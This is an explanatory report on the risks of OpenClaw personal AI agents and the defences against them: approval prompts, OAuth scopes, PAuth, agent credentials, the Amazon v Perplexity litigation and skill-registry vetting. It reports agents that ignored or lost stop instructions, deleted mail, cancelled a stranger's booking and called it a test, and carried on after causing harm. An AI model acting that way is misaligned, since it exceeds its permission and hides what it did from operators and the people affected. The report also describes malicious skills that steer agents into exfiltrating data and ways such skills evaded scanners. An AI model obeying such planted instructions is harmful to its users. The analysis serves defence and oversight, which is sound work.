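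Yue had taken two sensible precautions, a trial run and a clear instruction, but neither worked. Her mistake was relying on the agent to obey when she told it to wait and again when she told it to stop. A "stop" message is more text that the model may or may not act on, whereas shutting down the program ends the run whatever the model does. She might also have stopped the agent by revoking its access in her email account's settings, which she could have done from her phone.

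### Why a written instruction can fail

Yue explained that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. Her instruction to wait was in the earlier part, and the shorter version left it out, so the model kept working without it.

If she had put the instruction in one of the files that OpenClaw adds to the model's context every time, it would probably have survived compaction, but the model could still have ignored it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mostly involving programming tools. In 38 of them the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context. One agent wrote that it gets "focused on solving the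 problem" and skips checking the rules.

In 40 percent of the harmful cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover what was lost. In more than two-thirds of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a file they restored in a minute, so these figures probably exaggerate how bad a typical accident is. They still show why operators need backups that the agent can't reach.

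Telling an agent to ask first also leaves it to decide which actions need permission. The Melbourne agent called its cancellation a test, and it may not have treated a test as needing permission.

Newer models may follow instructions better. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested attacks on OpenClaw with four models available that spring and found large differences between them. Even against the most resistant model, about a third or more of the attacks succeeded in every category except the baseline. Operators now have better models, so the current rates may well be lower. But Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model still can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

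### What people do when an agent asks

An alternative is to have the software, rather than the model, require approval. The agent then can't act until a person clicks a button, no matter how much of the conversation it has lost. This doesn't prevent harm if the person approves an action they should have refused.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The participants who had to approve every action let through 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

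Some of those approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would call helpful. Excluding that request, the approval rate falls to about a third. But 35 percent approved the permanent deletion, and 21 percent let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling. These people had only 18 requests to review, each in plain English, and took less than two and a half minutes on average to review them all. An OpenClaw operator might face that many in an hour, some of them written in code.

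Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, so they had less protection than the people who approved actions one by one, though they felt just as much in control. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, and nobody had real money or files at stake, so the exact difference between the groups matters less than how often all the groups said yes.

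In a third group, an AI model reviewed each action first and passed the doubtful ones to a person. The model flagged all seven of the actions that went beyond the task, but people then approved 46 percent of them.

Professionals also get tired of these requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents to develop software and surveyed 115. Fewer than half of those who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, a fifth approved them by default, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The paper also cites a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93 percent of its requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests from a programming tool are probably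 fine, but someone who has just approved a long run of safe requests is badly prepared to notice a harmful one. In the paper's own survey, 59 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which many people install OpenClaw to handle.

According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), even an attentive person may be unable to judge an action, because the request may not contain the information they need. A request to cancel booking 48213 looks the same whether the booking belongs to the operator or to a stranger. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and that people tend to accept a system's suggestions, even wrong ones.

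*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. That is a sensible way to supervise an agent while watching it, but it doesn't help with one that runs every 30 minutes through the night, when nobody is watching.

### Following Singapore's advice at home

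IMDA wrote its OpenClaw guidance for both businesses and individuals. Much of it covers what to do before the agent starts work, which fits the evidence that people supervise running agents badly. It advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, and it recommends using several agents with narrow jobs rather than one that can do everything. Individuals can follow some of the technical advice much more easily than the rest.

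| Advice | How practical it is at home | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent on a separate device or rented server | Easy with an old laptop that holds no personal files | Harm through online accounts, such as MJ Rathbun's article |
| Give the agent its own accounts | Easy for a new email address, impossible for sorting the operator's existing inbox | Messages and posts that harm other people |
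| Enforce approval outside the prompt | Fairly easy for commands, because OpenClaw has a setting for it | Actions that the operator approves without understanding them |
| Test the limits before relying on them | Easy on copies of a few files | Failures that appear only at full scale, as in Yue's inbox |
| Keep passwords and keys in a vault, and have a separate program add them to each request | Hard without technical training | Misuse of access that the agent is supposed to have |

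Giving an agent separate accounts is the most effective precaution for the effort it takes. If Boyd's agent could have sent messages only from a new account without his address book, it would have had far fewer people to message. But many useful jobs need the operator's real accounts. Andrew's agent couldn't have booked his gym classes without his membership. An operator can sometimes compromise, for example by forwarding selected emails to the agent or limiting what its login permits.

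The approval step has to be outside the prompt because, according to IMDA, an agent may bypass or "forget" written prompts that signal when it should ask. IMDA suggests testing the approval step by asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it pauses, shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. Anyone can run this test in ten minutes with a folder of copies. The operator should also refuse approval once to check that the agent doesn't look for another way to delete the files.

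The guidance also calls for an off switch that the agent can't reach or change. A company might build one into its network. At home, a smart plug on the agent's computer would stop anything running on that machine, but it couldn't recall an email the agent had already sent.

IMDA warns against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, but many people are attracted to OpenClaw because it works while they sleep. Keeping up with security fixes also takes effort. By late April, OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates, and a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to it. In March, James Wilson of the security news show Risky Business told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't be comfortable running such agents without isolating them first, but that many people were "just spinning this up on their laptop".

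### What to expect of a reasonable operator

It is fair to expect operators to keep the agent away from bank accounts and irreplaceable files, back up whatever it can change, and restrict who can message it. They should also turn on approval for commands, and require it for payments, deletions and messages to strangers wherever the software allows. They should know how to cut the agent off without relying on it to follow instructions. These steps take an afternoon and don't require predicting what a model will do.

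Operators should also act on warnings. MJ Rathbun's operator and Andrew both carried on after learning that their agents had misbehaved. Both could have prevented harm, or further harm, without any technical skill, and the argument for blaming operators is strongest in cases like these.

It isn't realistic to expect a private person to read every request closely for months, or to understand a line of API code. If a court treated each click on "approve" as an informed decision, it would hold operators to a standard that most of Yan's volunteers failed in a few minutes. After Yue's experience, writing "ask me first" in the agent's instructions should count as only weak evidence of care if the operator could have turned on a real approval setting.

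Suppose an operator does everything on this list and asks the agent to find an earlier hospital appointment. The agent runs on an old laptop, has its own email address, and asks for approval before running a command that cancels an appointment by number. The operator assumes the appointment is their own and approves, and a stranger loses their place in the queue for surgery. The operator could have prevented this only by not using an agent for the job. The hospital's booking system could have prevented it by checking whose appointment it was, and the agent software could at least have shown a name next to the number.

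## Can account permissions be made narrow enough?

The hospital in that example is well placed to prevent the mistake. Every request an agent makes to an account goes to the service that holds the account, whatever software, model or settings the operator chose, and the service can check the request against its own records and refuse it. A model supplier sees more of the agent's reasoning but usually doesn't know who holds booking 48213. The hospital knows, though it can't tell why anyone wants to cancel the booking.

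Account services are also easier to reach than operators. A few companies, such as Google and Microsoft, hold a large share of the world's personal email and have big security teams. If one of them narrowed what agents could do in an account, the change would protect all its customers, including those who never change their settings, and the people they write to.

This argument is weaker for small services. The supplier of the Melbourne gym's booking software left out a basic check that members could cancel only their own bookings, and limiting an agent's permissions does not replace that check. If Andrew had given his agent permission to manage bookings, it could still have cancelled a stranger's booking. A permission to make bookings but not cancel them would have prevented the harm, if the supplier had thought to offer one.

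### How OAuth grants access

When an agent needs access to the operator's Gmail account, OAuth works like this:

1. **Registration.** Somebody registers the program with Google and receives a client ID. ("Client" is OAuth's word for a program that asks for access.)
2. **Request.** The agent software opens a Google page in the operator's browser and passes on its client ID and the scopes it wants.
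3. **Consent.** The operator signs in on Google's page, so the software never handles the password. A consent screen names the program and describes the access it wants, and the operator agrees or refuses.
4. **Token.** Google returns a short code, which the software exchanges for an access token and usually a refresh token.
5. **Scope check.** The software attaches the access token to each request. Google checks that the token is valid and that its scopes permit this type of request.
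6. **Expiry.** The access token lasts about an hour. The software can use the refresh token to get another without asking the operator, so the agent may keep its access for months.
7. **Revocation.** The operator can remove the program in the account's settings. Resetting the password also cuts off programs that read mail, under a policy that Google announced in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016).

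Anyone who holds an access token can use it. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond OAuth* that a leaked token therefore gives away all the access it carries. A malicious skill that copies the token can read the same mail as the agent. Revoking the token stops later requests, but it can't recall a sent message or erase copies that the agent has already sent to a model supplier.

### A permission to answer Anna

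If an operator tells the agent to "read my unread mail and answer Anna", the narrowest suitable pair of ordinary Gmail scopes is `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`. According to Knit's *Gmail Scopes*, a software vendor's guide, the first gives read-only access to emails, threads, labels and attachments, and the second lets a program send emails on the user's behalf. These scopes don't restrict the agent to reading unread mail or writing only to Anna.

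| What the agent tries to do | Did the operator ask for it? | Do the two scopes allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read Anna's new message and reply to her | Yes | Yes |
| Open a tax return attached to a five-year-old email | No | Yes |
| Send Anna's message to a stranger | No | Yes |
| Write to everyone who has ever emailed the operator | No | Yes, up to Gmail's sending limits |
| Delete the inbox | No | No |

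The last row shows that scopes can be useful. Summer Yue had asked her agent only to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and a read-only token is enough for that. If the agent had no other way into the account, it could not have deleted anything with that token, even if it had lost her whole instruction. A somewhat broader scope, `gmail.modify`, lets a program move messages to the trash but not delete them permanently, so the operator has time to recover them.

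Gmail's scopes are less helpful to an operator who wants the agent to write drafts but leave sending to a person. Knit's guide describes `gmail.compose` as a scope for drafts, but Google's description also includes sending. The operator would have to block the send command in the agent software instead.

The problems in the middle rows of the table are harder to fix. The `gmail.send` scope permits both a reply to Anna and a message to a stranger. Sharma and colleagues explain this by separating the type of action, such as "send", from its details, such as the recipient and the text. OAuth scopes normally limit only the type of action. When the researchers simulated attacks that changed the amount or recipient of a bank transfer, every altered request passed a scope check.

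A service could offer narrower scopes, but the number of scopes grows quickly. If each scope specifies one of 200 contacts an agent can write to, whether it can send attachments, and whether the permission lasts an hour, a day or a month, the service needs 1,200 scopes. Some details are also unknown when the user gives consent. In Sharma and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of a bank balance, and nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance.

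That is a good argument against trying to write a scope for every task, but a weaker one against simple limits. The researchers are right that a $500 cap would let an agent pay $499 when the user had asked it to pay $100, but an operator would much rather lose $399 than the whole account. A mail service could similarly limit an agent to existing contacts or to ten messages a day. Neither limit matches the operator's intention exactly, but both would greatly reduce the damage an agent could do.

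### Google's review and the private client

Google reviews apps that ask the public for access to their mail, and it classes the more powerful permissions, called scopes, as sensitive or restricted. `gmail.send` is sensitive, while `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose` are restricted. Google estimates that it takes two or three business days to verify an app's name and branding and ten to review its sensitive scopes. A restricted-scope review can take several weeks.

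Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires developers to show that their type of app qualifies and to explain why narrower scopes would not be enough. They must also submit a video showing the consent process and each requested scope in use. A commercial agent is roughly a task automation platform, and developers of those platforms must show how users create several workflows and where their data goes.

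If the app can access restricted data from or through a third-party server, an assessor approved by Google must also examine the app's security at least every 12 months. The assessor checks that the app can handle data securely and delete a user's data on request. This is a serious test of how a company protects people's mail, but it is much less informative about whether an agent will email the wrong person, which can happen even when the server is secure.

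A hobbyist who registers a private client can avoid the review. Google doesn't require verification for a personal app with fewer than 100 users, who can click through an "unverified app" warning. The developer must still follow Google's data policy. According to Google's *Authorization Errors*, refresh tokens for an unapproved client may stop working after seven days. The operator may therefore have to sign in again every week, but this doesn't limit what the agent can do during the week.

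This exception suits free agent software unusually well. If the OpenClaw Foundation registered one client for all its users, that client would soon pass 100 users and need verification. But when operators each register a private client, Google treats them as thousands of small apps, none of which it has to review, even though they all run much the same code.

Someone who only wants a program to read their own mail shouldn't need a yearly security assessment. But only the operator sees the warning screen and accepts the risk, which also falls on Anna and on strangers the agent might message. Google could keep the exception for reading mail and limit how many new people an unverified client can write to each day, a limit most private users would never notice.

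### Getting in without OAuth

Many operators won't encounter scopes at all, because OAuth is only one of several ways into an account.

| Way in | What limits the agent | Who appears to be acting | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token | The scopes the user granted | A registered program | Remove the program in the account settings |
| Password | Usually only what the user could do | The user | Change the password and end open sessions |
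| Interface key, a code that identifies an account to an API | Varies by service, and some keys have nearly all the account's powers | The owner of the key | Delete the key |
| Logged-in browser | Whatever extra checks the service makes | The user | End the browser session, or stop the agent |

Even Gmail offers an alternative to OAuth, an "app password" that lets a mail program use the whole mailbox with no list of scopes. In a browser where the operator is already logged in, an agent can click any button the operator could, including buttons for actions that Google would never have granted a scope for. The site may ask for a password or a code before an important change, but the agent may be able to supply either.

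A stricter OAuth process can backfire, because an operator who gets tired of registering a client and signing in again every week can open Gmail in the agent's browser instead. This gives the agent more power and leaves Google with less information. Many smaller services offer no OAuth permissions for personal agents, so even a careful operator can't choose narrower access. A service that wants people to use limited permissions has to make them at least as convenient as sharing a password.

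### Putting the details into the permission

One proposed fix is to include the details of an action in the permission itself. In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published Rich Authorization Requests, a way to do this. A program sends a structured request that can state the type of action, the amount and the recipient, instead of asking for a scope such as "transfer". The consent screen can then show "Pay $100 to Bob", and the service rejects the resulting token if it is used to pay anyone else.

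The standard supplies a format for these requests, but each service has to decide which details to accept and then enforce them. A mail provider could define a permission to send one message to Anna's address. A shop could define a permission to spend up to $200, which would have stopped the agent from buying the $900 coffee machine.

Sharma and colleagues object that if every action needs its own permission, the user is back to approving every step, which Yan's volunteers did badly. Structured requests also can't easily cover an amount the agent hasn't worked out yet.

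These drawbacks seem acceptable for rare and expensive actions. People might well read carefully one screen a week showing a payment to a new recipient, even if they would click through 50 a day about sorting newsletters.

### Telling the service that it is dealing with an agent

Another fix is to give the agent its own credential. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The credential would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents, and what that person has allowed it to do.

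The user would issue a credential that identifies the agent and sets out its permissions and their limits. A cryptographic signature would let the service check that nobody had altered it. The credential could also describe what the agent is bad at. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process a specialist's video assessment, so it suggests a diagnosis without using the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat. If the credential had stated that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have requested a human review.

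The paper also proposes separate credentials for work and home, so that an agent couldn't fill in a personal form with information from its user's office documents. It further proposes translating limits written in ordinary language into rules that a service can enforce. It argues that current limits are one-sided, because when an operator writes "never spend more than $200" in a prompt, the model receives the limit but the shop doesn't.

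This is a design for a system. Knowing that a request came from an agent doesn't make the request safe, but it does let a service treat agents differently from people. The hospital could let agents make appointments freely but ask the patient to confirm a cancellation by phone. A signed credential might also help an injured person find the operator, but only if the service keeps the record and the user's identity is real.

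Some relevant standards already exist or are being developed. An IETF standard from 2020 lets a token name both a user and the program acting for that user. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group has been developing a way for automated programs to sign their web requests, so that a site can verify which program sent them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity standards, including OAuth, to software agents, mainly inside organisations.

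These standards are voluntary, and they require shops to accept agent credentials and operators to set them up. Each side has little reason to do so while few on the other side have. An agent in a logged-in browser can also get in without showing any agent credential.

### Checking each request against the task

The most ambitious fix is PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues proposed in March 2026. It treats the user's task as the permission. Before the agent starts, each service involved receives the task and uses a language model to work out which requests to expect. Ordinary software then compares the agent's actual requests with the expected ones, and the user is asked about any that don't match.

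In one example, a user wants to pay Citi a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase bank account. Chase works out that it should expect one transfer from this user to Citi, for a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi reports a balance of $400 in a signed "envelope", a record of the number and where it came from. The agent passes the envelope to Chase but can't alter it without being detected. Chase then allows a payment of $100 to Citi. It would stop a payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, and check with the user.

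The researchers tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks involving banking, travel, shopping, office work and the chat service Slack. They created 634 harmful requests that changed details, swapped one tool for another or skipped a condition, such as a budget limit. PAuth accepted all the legitimate tasks and blocked all the harmful requests. The researchers also checked the results on a separate OpenClaw installation. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three requests and 26 at least five, so users avoided many approval screens.

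These results are excellent, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers assumed that the user's task was unambiguous and that the user had reviewed it carefully. The harmful requests they tested departed from a definite task, which is what PAuth is designed to detect. Even for tasks like these, no wrong interruptions in 100 tasks is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The researchers expect that when a service's model makes a mistake, PAuth will usually ask an unnecessary question rather than let a harmful request through.

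People often give personal agents vague jobs. "Sort out my inbox" doesn't specify which messages the agent should delete, and OpenClaw's half-hourly check may begin with no particular task from the operator. If the job is "answer Anna", Gmail could check that the reply goes to her, but checking the text would be much harder. Hidden instructions in another email could make the agent include the operator's bank details in the reply, and it would still pass the recipient check.

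PAuth would have suited the Melbourne gym case better. Andrew asked to move to the top of a waiting list, and a service applying PAuth properly should have treated cancelling a stranger's confirmed place as outside that task. Andrew would then have been asked about the cancellation before it happened, but he only received an apology afterwards.

The drawback is that every participating service has to run a language model, support the signed envelopes and receive the user's task. A bank might learn why a customer is making a payment as well as how much it is for. The PAuth paper predicts that language models will become common on websites, and large hosting companies are already adopting tools for this. But a service that lacks basic checks, such as a booking supplier that didn't check whose place it was cancelling, is unlikely to be among the first to install PAuth.

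### Amazon v Perplexity

A service that can't limit an agent precisely may prefer to block it. *Amazon v Perplexity* is the main American case on whether a service can legally block an agent that its customer wants to use. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms. It brought the case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute.

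Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a platform could withdraw a company's access even though users had shared their logins with that company. If the company kept using the accounts after a cease-and-desist letter, its access was unauthorised. In March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge found that the users' permission was no substitute for Amazon's.

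The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. The court's reasoning depended on how the Comet browser works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the customer's computer and loads Amazon's pages. Its assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

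The judges concluded that it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, including its claim that the assistant might not choose the best product or price.

The decision has limits. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court might rule differently on an agent with more autonomy, or on a company whose servers communicate directly with the website. The ruling came at an early stage of the case, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other law, including tort law, which covers negligence and product liability.

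A self-run OpenClaw agent normally sends its requests from the operator's own computer. Comet does the same, and that fact mattered most to the court. The operator would therefore be more likely than the maintainers or the model supplier to be the one who "accessed" a website. A company that hosts OpenClaw on its own servers looks more like Power Ventures.

The ruling protects the makers of agents by treating their users as the ones who act. The judges were concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But in a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could bring claims against them. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A user whose agent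 breaks those terms could lose the account or face a contract claim, although suing customers individually would be expensive for Amazon.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The ruling depended on a particular account of how Comet works, so proof that this account was wrong could matter a great deal.

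### When the gatekeeper is also a competitor

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking a different agent, Meta's personal assistant Muse, without waiting for another court order. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated the site's conditions of use. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse kept such details in secure storage and could use them without seeing them.

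Some of these objections are sensible. A shop can't apply special limits to an agent it can't recognise, and stored passwords are an obvious target for thieves. Amazon also compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

But Amazon has other reasons to keep rival agents away. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* explains that outside agents threaten its advertising business and its direct relationship with shoppers. Amazon is also investing in its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and an experimental agent, "Buy for Me". Perplexity told the appeals court that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The judges said barring Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon,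 Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

A broad right to refuse would affect journalism and research as well as shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, told the court that journalists and researchers also study platforms with automated tools that work through users' accounts. If a platform could make using any such tool a hacking offence by objecting to it, the platform could choose who was allowed to investigate it.

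A service can have both a real security concern and a commercial motive, so checking whether it applies the same rule to its own agent may be more useful than trying to identify its true motive. A shop that requires every agent, including its own, to get confirmation for purchases above $200 is protecting customers. Its security argument is much harder to believe if it lets its own agent spend freely and shuts out all others. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would go further by requiring the largest platforms to admit the agents their customers choose.

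Blocking agents that identify themselves also discourages identification. According to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record of Amazon's terms, an agent must identify itself in its web requests, must not imitate human behaviour and must answer truthfully when a page checks whether a visitor is human. An agent that follows those rules is easy to block, while an OpenClaw agent that ignores them and uses the operator's browser may get through as an ordinary customer. Services will get honest identification only if agents that identify themselves can usually do their jobs.

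## Does vetting add-ons keep harmful ones out?

An agent that identifies itself honestly to every shop may still be following a stranger's instructions if its operator has installed a skill the stranger wrote. A malicious skill uses the files, messages and logins that the operator already gave the agent, so it doesn't have to break into anything. Narrow account permissions only limit how much it can reach.

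The argument for having the registry check skills first, as Apple and Google check phone apps, is that most operators can't read code, and those who can seldom have time to read all of it. One competent check by the registry would protect all of them, and also the friends and colleagues whose messages pass through their agents, without thousands of operators having to repeat the same inspection. A registry can also notice that one account has published 300 near-identical skills, which no single operator would see, and it can remove a bad skill for everyone.

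### What a skill contains

A skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md, and some skills also include scripts and reference documents. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, in March 2026. They found that 44.3 percent contained executable code and the rest were plain language.

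Security companies have decades of practice at scanning code. A scanner can look for known malicious files or for commands that legitimate programs rarely use. Written instructions are harder to scan, because an attacker can phrase them in endless ways and their meaning depends on what the skill is for. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets. Its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The skill needs no code to steal the file, because the agent uploads it with its ordinary tools. In a backup skill, the same instruction might be legitimate.

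Yang and colleagues ran two scanners on test skills whose attacks were written in natural language. The scanners caught 7.5 and 11.8 percent of the malicious skills using fixed rules alone. When a language model also read the text, they caught 96.8 and 64.5 percent.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish add-ons, called skills, on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. Another security company, Koi, disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

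The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers, Google Workspace connectors and automatic updaters. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) lists 29 with names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, such as "clawhubb". Most of the skills had professional-looking documentation, with a "Prerequisites" section listing a helper program to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive that antivirus programs couldn't scan. On a Mac, a command that the user pasted into the Terminal window downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats and documents.

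One skill posed as a weather tool and sent the attacker a settings file containing the operator's keys for paid AI services. Two skills for Polymarket, a prediction market, appeared to work as advertised, but a command around line 180 of the code gave the attacker control of the computer. An operator who tried them would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

Antiy thinks technically skilled people were easy targets because they are used to installing extra components, while a novice might give up before finding the Terminal. It gives no data on victims to support this. If Antiy is right, vetting would protect experts as well as people who can't read code.

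Three different counts of the malicious skills are in circulation:

| Count | Source and date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi, disclosed 1 February | Malicious skills among all 2,857 then on ClawHub |
| 1,184 | Antiy, 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's whole upload history, including removed ones |
| 824 | Koi, updated 16 February | Koi's findings after the registry had passed 10,700 skills |

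The largest count is not the most recent, so the counts don't show how the campaign grew. Antiy searched the upload history and attributed the packages it counted to 12 accounts, with 677 from hightower6eu alone, while Koi scanned the marketplace as it grew. The total for a single account also depended on when it was counted. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, had analysed 314 skills from hightower6eu by 2 February and judged all of them malicious.

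These figures don't show how many people were harmed. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still online with a total of 14,285 downloads, but many people who download a skill never follow its installation instructions, and attackers can inflate download counts. Koi and Antiy also sell security products. Koi offered a free skill that operators could install from ClawHub to check other skills. By mid-February, Koi was reporting that some malicious skills posed as security scanners.

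### What ClawHub checks now

At first, ClawHub removed skills by hand and let users report them. A skill disappeared automatically once three people had reported it. On 7 February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill. VirusTotal compared the files with known malware, and an AI model summarised what the skill did. ClawHub approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned all active skills every day. OpenClaw said in the announcement that this was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language matches no virus signature.

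ClawHub at first scanned releases after publishing them, but now scans them before. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a new release stays out of search and can't be installed until it passes automated security checks. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub doesn't publish the release.

ClawScan, ClawHub's own AI-based review, makes the final judgment. It reviews a skill's instructions, files and requested permissions, along with findings from other scanners, including Nvidia's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. It mainly checks whether these are consistent with each other. For example, an email skill may need an email password, but a weather skill shouldn't. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, users see one of four results (Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious) and a separate risk level, which measures how much power the skill has.

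Some malicious skills got through earlier versions of these checks. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. One had a malicious command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Two more used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, months after that trick became well known, and ClawHub had given one of them a Pass.

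One of the other two skills, money-radar, offered financial advice and sent users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of links from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the advice after ClawHub had checked the skill. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, which the organiser had bought cheaply beforehand. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for real demand and lose money, even though they had never installed the skill.

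ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. These were only the ones that one team found in a registry of tens of thousands, so they can't be used to estimate how many there were. Attackers have since used the same kind of delay elsewhere. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. Checking every new release helps catch such code, but not instructions that a skill downloads while it runs.

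### Why a flag is different from a malicious skill

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on what ClawHub's scanners report. It compares three scanners on 67,453 skills from a snapshot of the registry taken on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal flagged 7.75 percent, a set of fixed rules flagged 6.57 percent, and SkillSpector flagged 48.71 percent. Only 468 skills, or 0.69 percent, had flags from all three. Of the flagged skills, 81.9 percent had a flag from just one scanner.

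The scanners look for different things, so this isn't necessarily a failure. VirusTotal mainly checks files for malware. SkillSpector checks for instructions and permissions that could do a lot of damage, whether or not the author means any harm. ClawScan ultimately classified only 206 skills, 0.3 percent of the total, as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those and SkillSpector 14. For the 50 that no scanner had flagged, ClawScan relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from.

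ClawScan labeled another 25,504 skills, or 37.8 percent, suspicious, meaning that someone should review them before trusting them. One of these skills controls Roku television devices, and its publisher is a known OpenClaw maintainer. It works as advertised, but it also accepts commands through Telegram, which its description doesn't make clear. Another skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer using an existing login. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan labeled it clean because it discloses what it does.

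Even a "malicious" verdict doesn't always mean that a skill attacks the person who installs it. ClawScan gave that verdict to a browsing skill that promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The operator might welcome that skill, but it would harm websites.

The study's obvious weakness is that an AI model produced nearly all the final verdicts, and people didn't check them for this release. It therefore measures how often the scanners agree, not how often they are right. Its authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, which makes SkillSpector. They disclose the lack of human labels, and their main finding, that no single scanner is enough, doesn't make either employer look good.

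### How often the scanners are wrong

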